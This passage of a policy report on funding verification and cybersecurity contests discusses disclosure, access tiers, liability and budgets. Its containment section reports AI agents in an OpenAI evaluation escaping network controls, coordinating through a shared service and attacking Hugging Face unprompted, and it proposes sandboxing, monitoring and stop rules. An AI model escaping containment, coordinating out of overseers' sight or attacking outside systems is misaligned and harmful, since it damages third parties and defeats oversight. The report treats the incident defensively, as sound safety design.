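The critics' case is strongest against verified code generation. An AI company can train a model on a large set of specifications because the proof checker grades every attempt automatically. But models have improved quickly at these tasks without a grand challenge, so another contest would probably add little. That progress also weakens the case for funding better provers, and was partly why ARIA dropped its grant for AI methods. A sponsor should do more good by funding specifications, checkers and finished components, which AI companies have less reason to produce. The critic who wanted guarantees first asked for something similar.

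Gatekeepers add little to general capability, but they could lead operators to put AI in charge of more machinery. ARIA hopes that guarantees will let AI work where people now have to oversee every step. That is a benefit if the world model is good, but operators would create a new danger if they removed human oversight because of a proof based on a poor model.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, shows how attackers and defenders can both gain. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair software flaws. DARPA says all seven finalists' systems are now open source. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that one of them has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and that developers have fixed 36. An attacker with the same system could look for the 26 vulnerabilities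 not yet fixed. Woeste's organisation handled the contest's bug reports, so her favourable view of its legacy is not independent.

A sponsor can limit the capability gain by requiring entrants to use existing models instead of training new ones, though this rule excludes some promising methods and is hard to enforce. It can also keep the full records of proof attempts private, since they make good training data, but this leaves researchers with less to learn from.

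### Fictional and retired targets

An attack on something nobody uses does little harm. For AIxCC, the organisers planted artificial bugs in copies of real open-source projects. Entrants' systems found 22 of these in the semifinal and patched 15, according to DARPA, but they also found a real bug in SQLite3, a database program that runs on billions of devices. Woeste counts 27 candidate flaws in real projects, including curl, though some turned out not to matter for security. An organiser who uses copies of real software therefore has to be ready for entrants to find flaws that also exist in the original.

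A gatekeeper contest can use a grid with realistic equipment and an invented layout. Entrants would prove their theorem for every grid within stated limits, and an operator could later check privately whether its own grid falls within them. However, an invented grid may lack the features that make a real one hard to control.

The same approach works for hazardous substances. If the theorem is that a machine never makes anything on a list, whatever the list contains, the contest can use a list of harmless substances and a licensed operator can load the real one afterwards. This tests the mechanism that enforces the list, but specialists still have to judge in private whether the real list is complete.

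Retired software contains real mistakes and costs almost nothing to obtain, but the published fixes may be in the training data of an entrant's model, and some owners may still run the old version. The organiser should check for both.

### Disclosure with a deadline

If someone finds a flaw in live software during a contest, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the developer privately, allows a fixed time for repair, and then publishes the flaw. Without a deadline, a developer could leave users exposed indefinitely.

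The right deadline depends partly on how soon someone else will find the same flaw. If the chance of this is 1% each week, it is 11% over twelve weeks. If widely available AI tools raise the weekly chance to 10%, the twelve-week chance is 72%. Secrecy then protects users much less, and a deadline of a week or two may be better for serious flaws. Volunteer projects can't always work that fast, but a proposed patch helps, and in several AIxCC cases developers received one with the report.

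Somebody also has to confirm each flaw before it reaches the developers. After AIxCC, the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates, which took several rounds of testing and much coordination with the teams. It found that some fell outside what the affected project treats as a security problem. Some projects had already fixed their bugs, and Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had given them the contest's test programs, which found the same bugs again. That did no harm here, but it shows that an embargo has to cover the tools that reveal a flaw as well as the report.

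Flaws in the safeguards of AI models need separate reporting arrangements. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report such flaws to AI companies. This would be a problem in a contest like ARIA's Arena, where entrants attack one another's AI agents. A trick that works on one agent may work on every product built on the same model, so the organiser should agree on a contact and a deadline with each model's developer before the first round.

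### Open proofs and restricted access

Secrecy conflicts with the purpose of a guarantee. ARIA makes its cybersecurity teams publish specifications and proofs on the grounds that outsiders can trust a verified system only if they can inspect the claims and the evidence. In its plan for the Arena, ARIA also promises that anyone will eventually be able to read the results, including transcripts, and warns that "Security by Obscurity creates a dangerously unstable system".

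An honest guarantee lists its assumptions, which shows attackers what the proof doesn't cover. In the WireGuard example, an attacker would start with the identity service, which the guarantee assumes is trustworthy. For software, publishing is usually still right, because developers can often repair a weakness quickly and attackers would probably have found it anyway. This argument is much weaker for a power grid that takes years to rebuild, and it fails for biological hazards.

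A sponsor can therefore sort the material into three tiers:

- Public: the theorem, the proof, the checker and the fictional test data.
- Vetted entrants and reviewers: unfixed flaws, attack tools and realistic models, which they use only on the organiser's computers.
- The operator and a few independent inspectors: data about real infrastructure and lists of real hazards.

The drawback of the third tier is that outsiders have to rely on the inspectors' judgement that the real system meets the theorem's conditions. The organiser should say so whenever it announces a third-tier result, and publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld files, as it does for sealed tests.

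ARIA checks applicants to its cybersecurity call for identity, conflicts of interest and any risk to national security, while the original design of its Arena lets anyone in the world take part. Vetting takes time and keeps out skilled people who prefer to remain anonymous, and someone who passes may still leak. It makes sense only for the restricted tiers, because a contest that uses public specifications and invented tasks has little to gain from it.

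### Containing entrants' AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one had directed them to do this. A contest that invites hundreds of teams to enter agents trained to find weaknesses would run a similar risk with software the organiser knows far less well.

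The organiser should therefore run the agents itself whenever a round involves attacks. ARIA's March 2026 design left entrants to host their own agents, which is cheaper and makes it easier to take part, but an organiser can't contain a program that runs on somebody else's computer. If the organiser hosts the agents, entrants have to hand over their software. ARIA already lists theft of other participants' code and strategies as a threat to the Arena, as well as agents breaking out of their sandbox.

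OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains what went wrong, and its findings suggest several requirements for a contest:

- Separation. Agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. Each entrant's agent should have its own machine, with no shared place where two agents can both write.
- Several barriers. A break-in at one service must not be enough to reach the internet. An agent that depends on a model hosted by an AI company needs some outside connection, so the organiser should provide a relay that carries only requests to that model. The relay becomes part of the trusted base.
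- Monitoring. OpenAI had tools that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current tools would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight.
- Ordinary safeguards. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when OpenAI used the instructions and software of its public product. Only a vetted red team should get models with reduced safeguards.

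OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their shared messages. Agents that got stuck tried increasingly risky methods instead of giving up. A contest with a ladder of targets could provoke the same behaviour, because its hardest target is deliberately set out of reach. Under the rules, an agent should lose no points for stopping and reporting that it cannot solve a task. Any entry that leaves the permitted area should score zero for the whole round, even if its answer is correct.

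### Who can stop a round

Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

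A contest needs the same rule and a safety committee that decides when the round may resume. ARIA plans a committee for its Arena that gives independent opinions on disclosure, rule changes and challenges that might produce dangerous abilities. ARIA doesn't mention in its plan whether anyone can stop a challenge. The committee's opinions can improve the design of a round, but they may come too late once an agent has escaped.

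A stronger arrangement would let the technician on duty or any committee member pause a round at once, but require a majority of the committee to restart it. Committee members should not work for the sponsor or any entrant, and their pay should not depend on whether the round finishes. The organiser should extend every team's deadline by the length of the pause, so entrants have less reason to press for a quick restart.

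Pausing for a false alarm will cost money, but much less than a serious escape. Suppose a one-day pause costs £20,000 and would prevent an escape that causes £10 million of damage. Pausing is then worthwhile if the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. Too many false alarms would still drive entrants away, so the committee should publish the reason for each pause afterwards.

### Who pays if an agent causes damage

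An organiser has little legal guidance on liability. Anthropic has warned that responsibility for what autonomous AI does remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). A private lawsuit over the July attack claims that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

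California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called its practices a public nuisance (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state wants OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the state also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation and that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

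The contest's contracts should settle in advance who pays for damage caused by an agent. The organiser should pay if an agent escapes because the sandbox was set up badly, and the entrant should pay if it told its agent to attack an outside company. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent escapes without being told to, through a flaw nobody knew about. The organiser is usually better placed than a small team to bear that cost, because it controls the environment and can buy insurance for it.

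Entrants also need a safe harbour, which is a promise that the organiser won't take action against them for attacks within the rules. Those rules must be precise. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that teams testing AI systems adopt the formal rules of engagement that cybersecurity red teams use. For a contest, these would specify which machines entrants may attack, which methods they may use and whom they must call if something goes wrong.

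ARIA says it might offer shared liability or a safe harbour to the company that runs its Arena, but warns that this may not always be possible. Neither would stop an injured outsider or a state from suing, so the sponsor also needs insurance or a reserve.

### A checklist before launch

A sponsor should be able to point to written evidence for each of these:

1. Someone outside the organising team has described the worst use of each planned output, and who would be able to make that use of it.
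2. Every target is fictional or retired, or its owner has agreed in writing to the test.
3. Specialists have reviewed any specification that concerns biological or chemical hazards, before any entrant sees it.
4. The organiser has a contact and a repair deadline for each piece of live software or AI model in which entrants might find flaws, and has hired people to confirm reports.
5. Each file belongs to an access tier, and the rules say what outsiders will be able to inspect and when.
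6. Everyone with access to a restricted tier has passed the checks for it.
7. The prize money rewards useful components and specifications, and the sponsor has decided which models entrants may use and which records to publish.
8. An independent team has tried to break out of the contest's computers, and the organiser has repaired every weakness it found.
9. In an unannounced drill at night, the person on duty stopped every agent within 30 minutes.
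10. The contracts cover escapes that nobody intended, and the insurer has read the rules of engagement.

No round that involves attacks should start until the second, eighth and ninth items are in place. A vericoding round on invented tasks can start sooner, provided the entrants' agents can reach the internet only through the relay to their model.

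## What sponsors could fund and what the money buys

A sponsor that offers a £1m prize will spend well over £1m, because it must also pay for specifications, computers, attackers and the safeguards in the checklist. The extra cost depends on the format and on whether the sponsor or the entrants pay for failed attempts.

### Who pays for failure

An inducement prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance to whoever meets a stated goal. If nobody meets it, the sponsor keeps the money and the entrants lose what they spent. If a team has to spend £3m to build and verify a system for a £10m prize, it needs at least a 30% chance of winning to break even on average. It also has to find the £3m first, which rules out most university groups and small companies.

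With a grant, the sponsor pays the team while it works and loses the money if the work fails. A team without savings can take part, but only if the sponsor selects its proposal.

Under a service contract, the sponsor buys a defined piece of work, and the payment terms determine who bears the risk. ARIA's red team, for example, loses money if a report isn't good enough. For the Scaling Trust Arena, ARIA planned to reimburse the company building the platform for its time and materials. ARIA would bear most of the cost of overruns, but the company would need enough cash to cover its spending until ARIA paid.

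| Way of paying | Who pays for failed attempts | Who can afford to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | Entrants | Teams with savings, investors or a willing employer |
| Grant | Sponsor | Any team the sponsor selects |
| Service contract | Depends on the payment terms | Firms that can wait for payment |
| Bounty | Hunters | Anyone, if a search is cheap |

Challenge Works (2026), which has designed and run more than 100 prizes, summarises an economic model by Wright (1983) for choosing between grants, contracts and prizes. In the model, grants and contracts suit predictable work, while prizes are better when nobody knows what the research will cost. By this rule, a sponsor should buy the contest platform and the specification review under contract. A prize makes more sense for a gatekeeper that may be impossible to build.

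DARPA has mixed these methods. Its Cyber Grand Challenge offered a choice of tracks, including one in which entrants paid their own costs, according to InformationWeek's *DARPA Cyber Defense Challenge*. DARPA then promised each finalist team $750,000 to prepare for the final. In the later AIxCC competition, the seven best semifinalists won $2 million each (DARPA 2024), a total of $14 million, compared with $8.5 million for the winners of the final. Large payments at the halfway stage keep entry open at the start and still let teams without rich backers finish the work.

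### What research on prizes has found

The most useful study for a contest designer is *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012), which examines a $10 million prize for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. It draws on interviews and surveys of the people involved and on observation of the competition as it happened. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles, mostly with money from team members and their friends and families. Together they spent far more than the prize was worth, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Entrants said they wanted publicity, new markets or fun, and many did not care much about winning.

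Other prizes have attracted similar sums. Challenge Works cites research by Kay (2011), which found that entrants in two space competitions spent about ten times the prize money. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for a reusable crewed spacecraft led to over $100 million of investment.

A sponsor could easily read too much into these ratios. Some of the spending paid for many teams to solve the same problem, and some might have happened anyway. Cars and spacecraft also attract more publicity than a proof about a login server. Paradigm's Spec Hunt, which offered only points, shows that verification can draw volunteers, but each attempt was one short program, and few people will spend a year on a verified component for fun.

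Sponsors can add medals or other recognition to prize money at little cost. Challenge Works describes a study by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) of prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England awarded between 1839 and 1939. Doubling the number of awards brought in 33% more entrants. Medals increased patenting more than cash did, probably because inventors could use them to advertise.

In 9,661 software contests, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) found that adding competitors lowered average performance, because each had less chance of winning. On problems that needed knowledge from several fields, it also raised the chance of an exceptional solution, and this outweighed the drop in average performance. A sponsor should therefore open the hardest targets to everyone. For routine proofs, a smaller group of entrants would probably work harder.

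In a small randomised trial, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) offered some entrants in a software contest a single $15,000 prize and others the same sum split between ten winners. About a third of each group submitted a proposal, and average quality was similar, but the single prize produced more novel ideas. Novelty is valuable when nobody knows how to build a gatekeeper, but it matters less in a vericoding round, where a sponsor may prefer fifty dependable components to one clever one.

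All this evidence is limited by the difficulty of estimating what would have happened without the prize, which *Innovation inducement prizes* describes as the main problem. Challenge Works, which has an interest in promoting prizes, accepts that few studies have estimated this convincingly. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, is more sceptical. Drawing on British, French and American records, she concluded that prize systems run by administrators had several disadvantages in design and practice. She also warns that famous examples such as the Longitude Prize may mislead.

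Writing the rules is hard. The car competition began with one class and one race, but the organisers had to split it into two divisions and add two more races. *A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018) starts from the difficulty of listing every desirable feature in advance. In its model, as Challenge Works summarises it, entrants who compete only for a cash prize neglect whatever the rules do not measure. Winners who keep their patents also have a commercial reason to make the product usable.

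The same reasoning applies to verified software, whose specification never covers everything that users want. ARIA's cybersecurity teams own their programs. But if a team has taken no steps to sell or deploy a program within a year of the project's end, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require an open release.

### What sponsors have actually paid

The table combines ARIA's plans with DARPA's past competitions.

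| Programme | Who gets the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA cybersecurity | Eight projects | £22m |
| | Red team | £2–3m (planned) |
| Scaling Trust Arena | Company running the platform | About £10m over three years (planned) |
| | Entrants | £250,000 a quarter, plus £1m a season (planned) |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Seven finalists, to prepare | $750,000 each |
| | Top three teams | $3.75m in total |
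| AIxCC | Seven semifinalists | $2m each |
| | Top three finalists | $8.5m in total |

Prizes can be a small part of the cost of a challenge. Fiona Murray, who led the study of the car prize, told MIT News that governments know grants are expensive to run but "think that prizes come for free". The Cyber Grand Challenge had a budget of $55 million, according to Communications of the ACM, so the final prizes were about 7% of it. If a season of the Arena lasts a year, ARIA's March 2026 plan implies £6m in prizes over three years, and £10m for the platform. ARIA called the quarterly sum tentative and has since redesigned the Arena as a physical space, so both figures may change.

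ARIA originally set aside £20m for its cybersecurity call, with about £2.5–3.5m for each blue team. It has now committed £22m to eight projects, an average of £2.75m each. ARIA does not say whether the £22m includes the red team.

DARPA says AIxCC awarded more than $29 million in prizes in total. CyberScoop reported that the organisers set aside another $1.4 million for teams that could show their systems working in critical infrastructure.

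### The computing bill

ARIA expects each blue team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week round. The programme runs for 65 weeks, from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027, enough time for about seven rounds with short breaks between them. At £200,000 each, seven rounds would cost £1.4m, nearly half of a £3m grant.

The other £1.6m covers everything else. For a team of four working for 15 months, that is £320,000 per person per year, including overheads. This should attract good specialists, though AI companies may pay more. A sponsor that cut the computing budget to hire more people would lose much of the benefit of using AI, since ARIA relies on AI to write proofs that a small team could not write in six weeks.

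Computing can cost far less in a short contest. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost of the final round at $359,000 for all seven teams, of which $82,000 went to language model queries. That was about $152 for each successful task. These figures exclude the two years of development before the final.

The AIxCC organisers gave every team a budget for computing and another for language models. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, says that it and the winner spent the most on language models, while the third-placed team spent about half as much. Three teams are too few to show that spending caused the ranking. But if entrants pay these costs themselves, the results may partly depend on who has the most money, so the sponsor should give everyone the same allowance.

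### Where money is available now

ARIA is the largest public sponsor in this field whose budget is known in detail. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59m, including the cybersecurity projects, and Scaling Trust has £49.8m. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for blue-team proposals, with decisions due on 30 November. Teams normally have to do more than half of the work in Britain. The ARIA call excludes projects that only build tools, so anyone who wants to write specifications or improve a checker may need another sponsor unless the checker itself is the product.

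Philanthropists have supported related work. Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund offered $9.2 million in 2024, with money from the trading firm XTX Markets (Riehl 2026, *Milestone Prize in Formal Verification*). The fund also supports an annual $5,000 prize from the American Mathematical Society for influential work in formal verification. That sum would not pay for a project, but recognition from a respected society could help the winner attract other funding.

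Companies mostly pay for work on their own products, as Paradigm does with its compiler. A company knows its software and will probably fix the flaws entrants find, but it has less reason to pay for a shared specification that competitors could use.

A bill before the US Congress could create a much larger source of prizes. It would direct the National Science Foundation (NSF) to run AI competitions with prizes of at least $1 million, and at least $10 million for one on cancer, according to Senator Cory Booker's office in *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026). The possible subjects include cybersecurity and explainability. The NSF would have to write a problem statement, success measures and a validation protocol for each competition, and these requirements would suit a challenge with machine-checked proofs.

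No sponsor should rely on this bill yet. An earlier version failed to advance in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes*. Members of both parties reintroduced it in February 2026, and the House version was still in committee in September, according to PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026). The bill also provides no money, as congress.wiki's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) notes, so the NSF would have to find it elsewhere. It could accept contributions from companies, charities and other public bodies. If the bill passes, a private sponsor could therefore pay for an NSF competition on verified software, but its contribution could not influence who wins.

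### A worked budget for each format

The budgets below are this report's own estimates, not figures from any sponsor. They assume a specialist costs £150,000 a year, or £90 an hour, including overheads. All amounts below are in thousands of pounds.

| | Verified code | Gatekeepers | Bounty | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task design | 144 | 600 | 75 | 188 |
| Specification review | 144 | 150 | 108 | 126 |
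| Platform | 150 | 300 | 75 | 188 |
| Attackers | 50 | 150 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Computing | 100 | 100 | 25 | 2,800 |
| Prizes | 250 | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| Grants to builders, without computing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Management | 150 | 150 | 75 | 188 |
| Total | 988 | 1,950 | 908 | 8,690 |

The verified code budget pays for one round with 200 functions, 20 modules and 2 components. Designing them takes 2 hours per function, 30 per module and 300 per component, or 1,600 hours altogether. A separate team then spends another 1,600 hours writing its own specifications and comparing them with the first set. Both teams get more time than the 40 minutes per task spent on the CLEVER benchmark, which proved too little. Twenty entrants get £5,000 each for computing.

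Building the simulated system is the main expense in the gatekeeper contest. Two teams each spend two person-years building a simulator, so that the organiser can test every gatekeeper on a second one. Running the simulations costs little, but training hostile controllers against each finalist takes a person-year. The budget covers one modest system, such as a town with a battery, but not tests on real equipment.

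The bounty runs for a year on a system that someone else has already built and proved. If 600 reports pass the automatic checks and each takes two person-hours to review, as many did at curl, the reviews cost £108,000. Another £150,000 pays for five serious searches at £30,000 each, so that a prize can't go unclaimed simply because nobody looked. The sponsor keeps any of the £400,000 in prize money that hunters don't win.

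For the repeated rounds, two blue teams receive £3m each for 15 months of work, and their computing is budgeted separately. The red team costs more than half of what ARIA expects to pay for its own red team. It has far fewer systems to attack, but it still needs people who understand networks, compilers and proofs. Reviewers spend 100 hours on each of the 14 specifications. The prizes go to attackers who find further flaws after the attack week.

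Specification work is probably the least certain cost. If it takes twice as long as planned, the verified code round costs £1.28m instead of £988,000. A sponsor who runs short should cut the prizes before cutting the review, because entrants often have motives other than money, but a faulty specification makes their work useless. None of the budgets includes insurance, a reserve for damage by escaped agents or the cost of repairing flaws in other people's software.

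### What £1m, £10m and £50m could buy

These sums are total budgets, not advertised prizes. With £1m, a sponsor could fund either a bounty or a round of verified code generation (vericoding). The bounty is the better choice if a widely used system already comes with a guarantee, because the money directly funds testing of something people rely on. Otherwise, a vericoding round can produce new components and a set of reviewed specifications.

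A sponsor interested in repeated rounds could fund a pilot with £1m. One eight-week round with a single blue team would cost about £430,000 at the rate of a £3m grant. That leaves over £500,000 for attackers, review and management, though starting up a team for only eight weeks would be inefficient. A gatekeeper contest would exceed this budget, since it would cost £1.15m even without the second simulator or any prizes.

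With £10m, the sponsor could run the two-team programme for £8.7m and then offer a separate £900,000 bounty on the finished systems. If the aim is secure software, this is a better use of the money than ten vericoding rounds, because the same team can work on a component long enough to repair it. If the sponsor mainly wants to know whether gatekeepers work, it could first spend £2m on a simulated contest. It would then spend the remaining £8m on equipment and a second contest only if the first produced a gatekeeper that an operator would want.

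£50m is the scale of a national programme, close to the whole of Scaling Trust. One possible division is:

- £24m for eight blue teams
- £6m for two independent red teams
- £6m for three gatekeeper contests
- £3m for three rounds of verified code generation
- £3m for three years of bounties
- £8m for hardware tests, insurance, independent evaluation and the adoption of finished systems

The second red team is worth its cost at this size, because one team would have too little time to attack eight systems in a week. The sponsor should keep most of the later money uncommitted. If the first gatekeeper contest fails to attract useful entries, for example, the sponsor can move the other £4m to software.

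### Paying only for what would not happen anyway

AI companies are already improving proof-writing models for their own reasons, and Google DeepMind verified parts of Signal's protocol without a contest. A prize for something these companies will soon do anyway may look successful because somebody wins it, but the sponsor has achieved only what wouldn't have happened without the money.

Suppose a £1m prize raises the chance that someone verifies a popular component within two years from 60% to 80%. The sponsor pays in 80% of cases, so the expected cost is £800,000, but the chance of success has risen by only 20 percentage points. In general:

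cost per additional success = prize × P(success with the prize) / [P(success with the prize) − P(success without it)]

For this component, the result is £4m. For a neglected component whose chance rises from 5% to 40%, it is about £1.1m, even though the contest is more likely to end without a winner. In practice these probabilities are guesses, but asking several independent experts to estimate them before launch would reveal the worst choices. The calculation leaves out running costs, which the sponsor pays whether or not anyone wins.

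Before announcing targets, the organiser should try them on the best available models with a generous computing budget and remove any the models solve. The organiser should repeat this test during the contest. If an ordinary public model later solves a target, the rules can move that target's prize to the next rung of the ladder. Entrants may already have spent money working on the target, so the sponsor should announce this rule at the start and offer a small payment for completed work.

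Sponsors can adjust grants as work proceeds by funding them in stages. The first phase of ARIA's £18m award for AI methods funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, so ARIA was able to cancel the main award before committing most of the money. An earlier £14.2m ARIA call for proof tools had a decision point after 12 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. In ARIA's cybersecurity programme, the targets can change every eight weeks.

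Staged funding also has drawbacks. A team that may lose its funding in two months will find it hard to recruit and may avoid work that takes longer than one round. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee salaries for a year while leaving the targets and computing budget open to change. If a new model finishes the planned proof in a week, the team can move on to a harder component.

A sponsor can sometimes have good reason to pay for work that an AI company could do. The company might keep its proof private or verify only its own products, while the sponsor can require an open specification and a program that anyone may inspect. The sponsor can also hold back part of the money until someone uses the result, as the AIxCC organisers did with their $1.4 million. Even if an AI company's next model writes the proof for a verified SSH server, somebody still has to persuade administrators to replace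 the server they have. The last 20% of a prize might therefore depend on three independent organisations running the verified server for six months.
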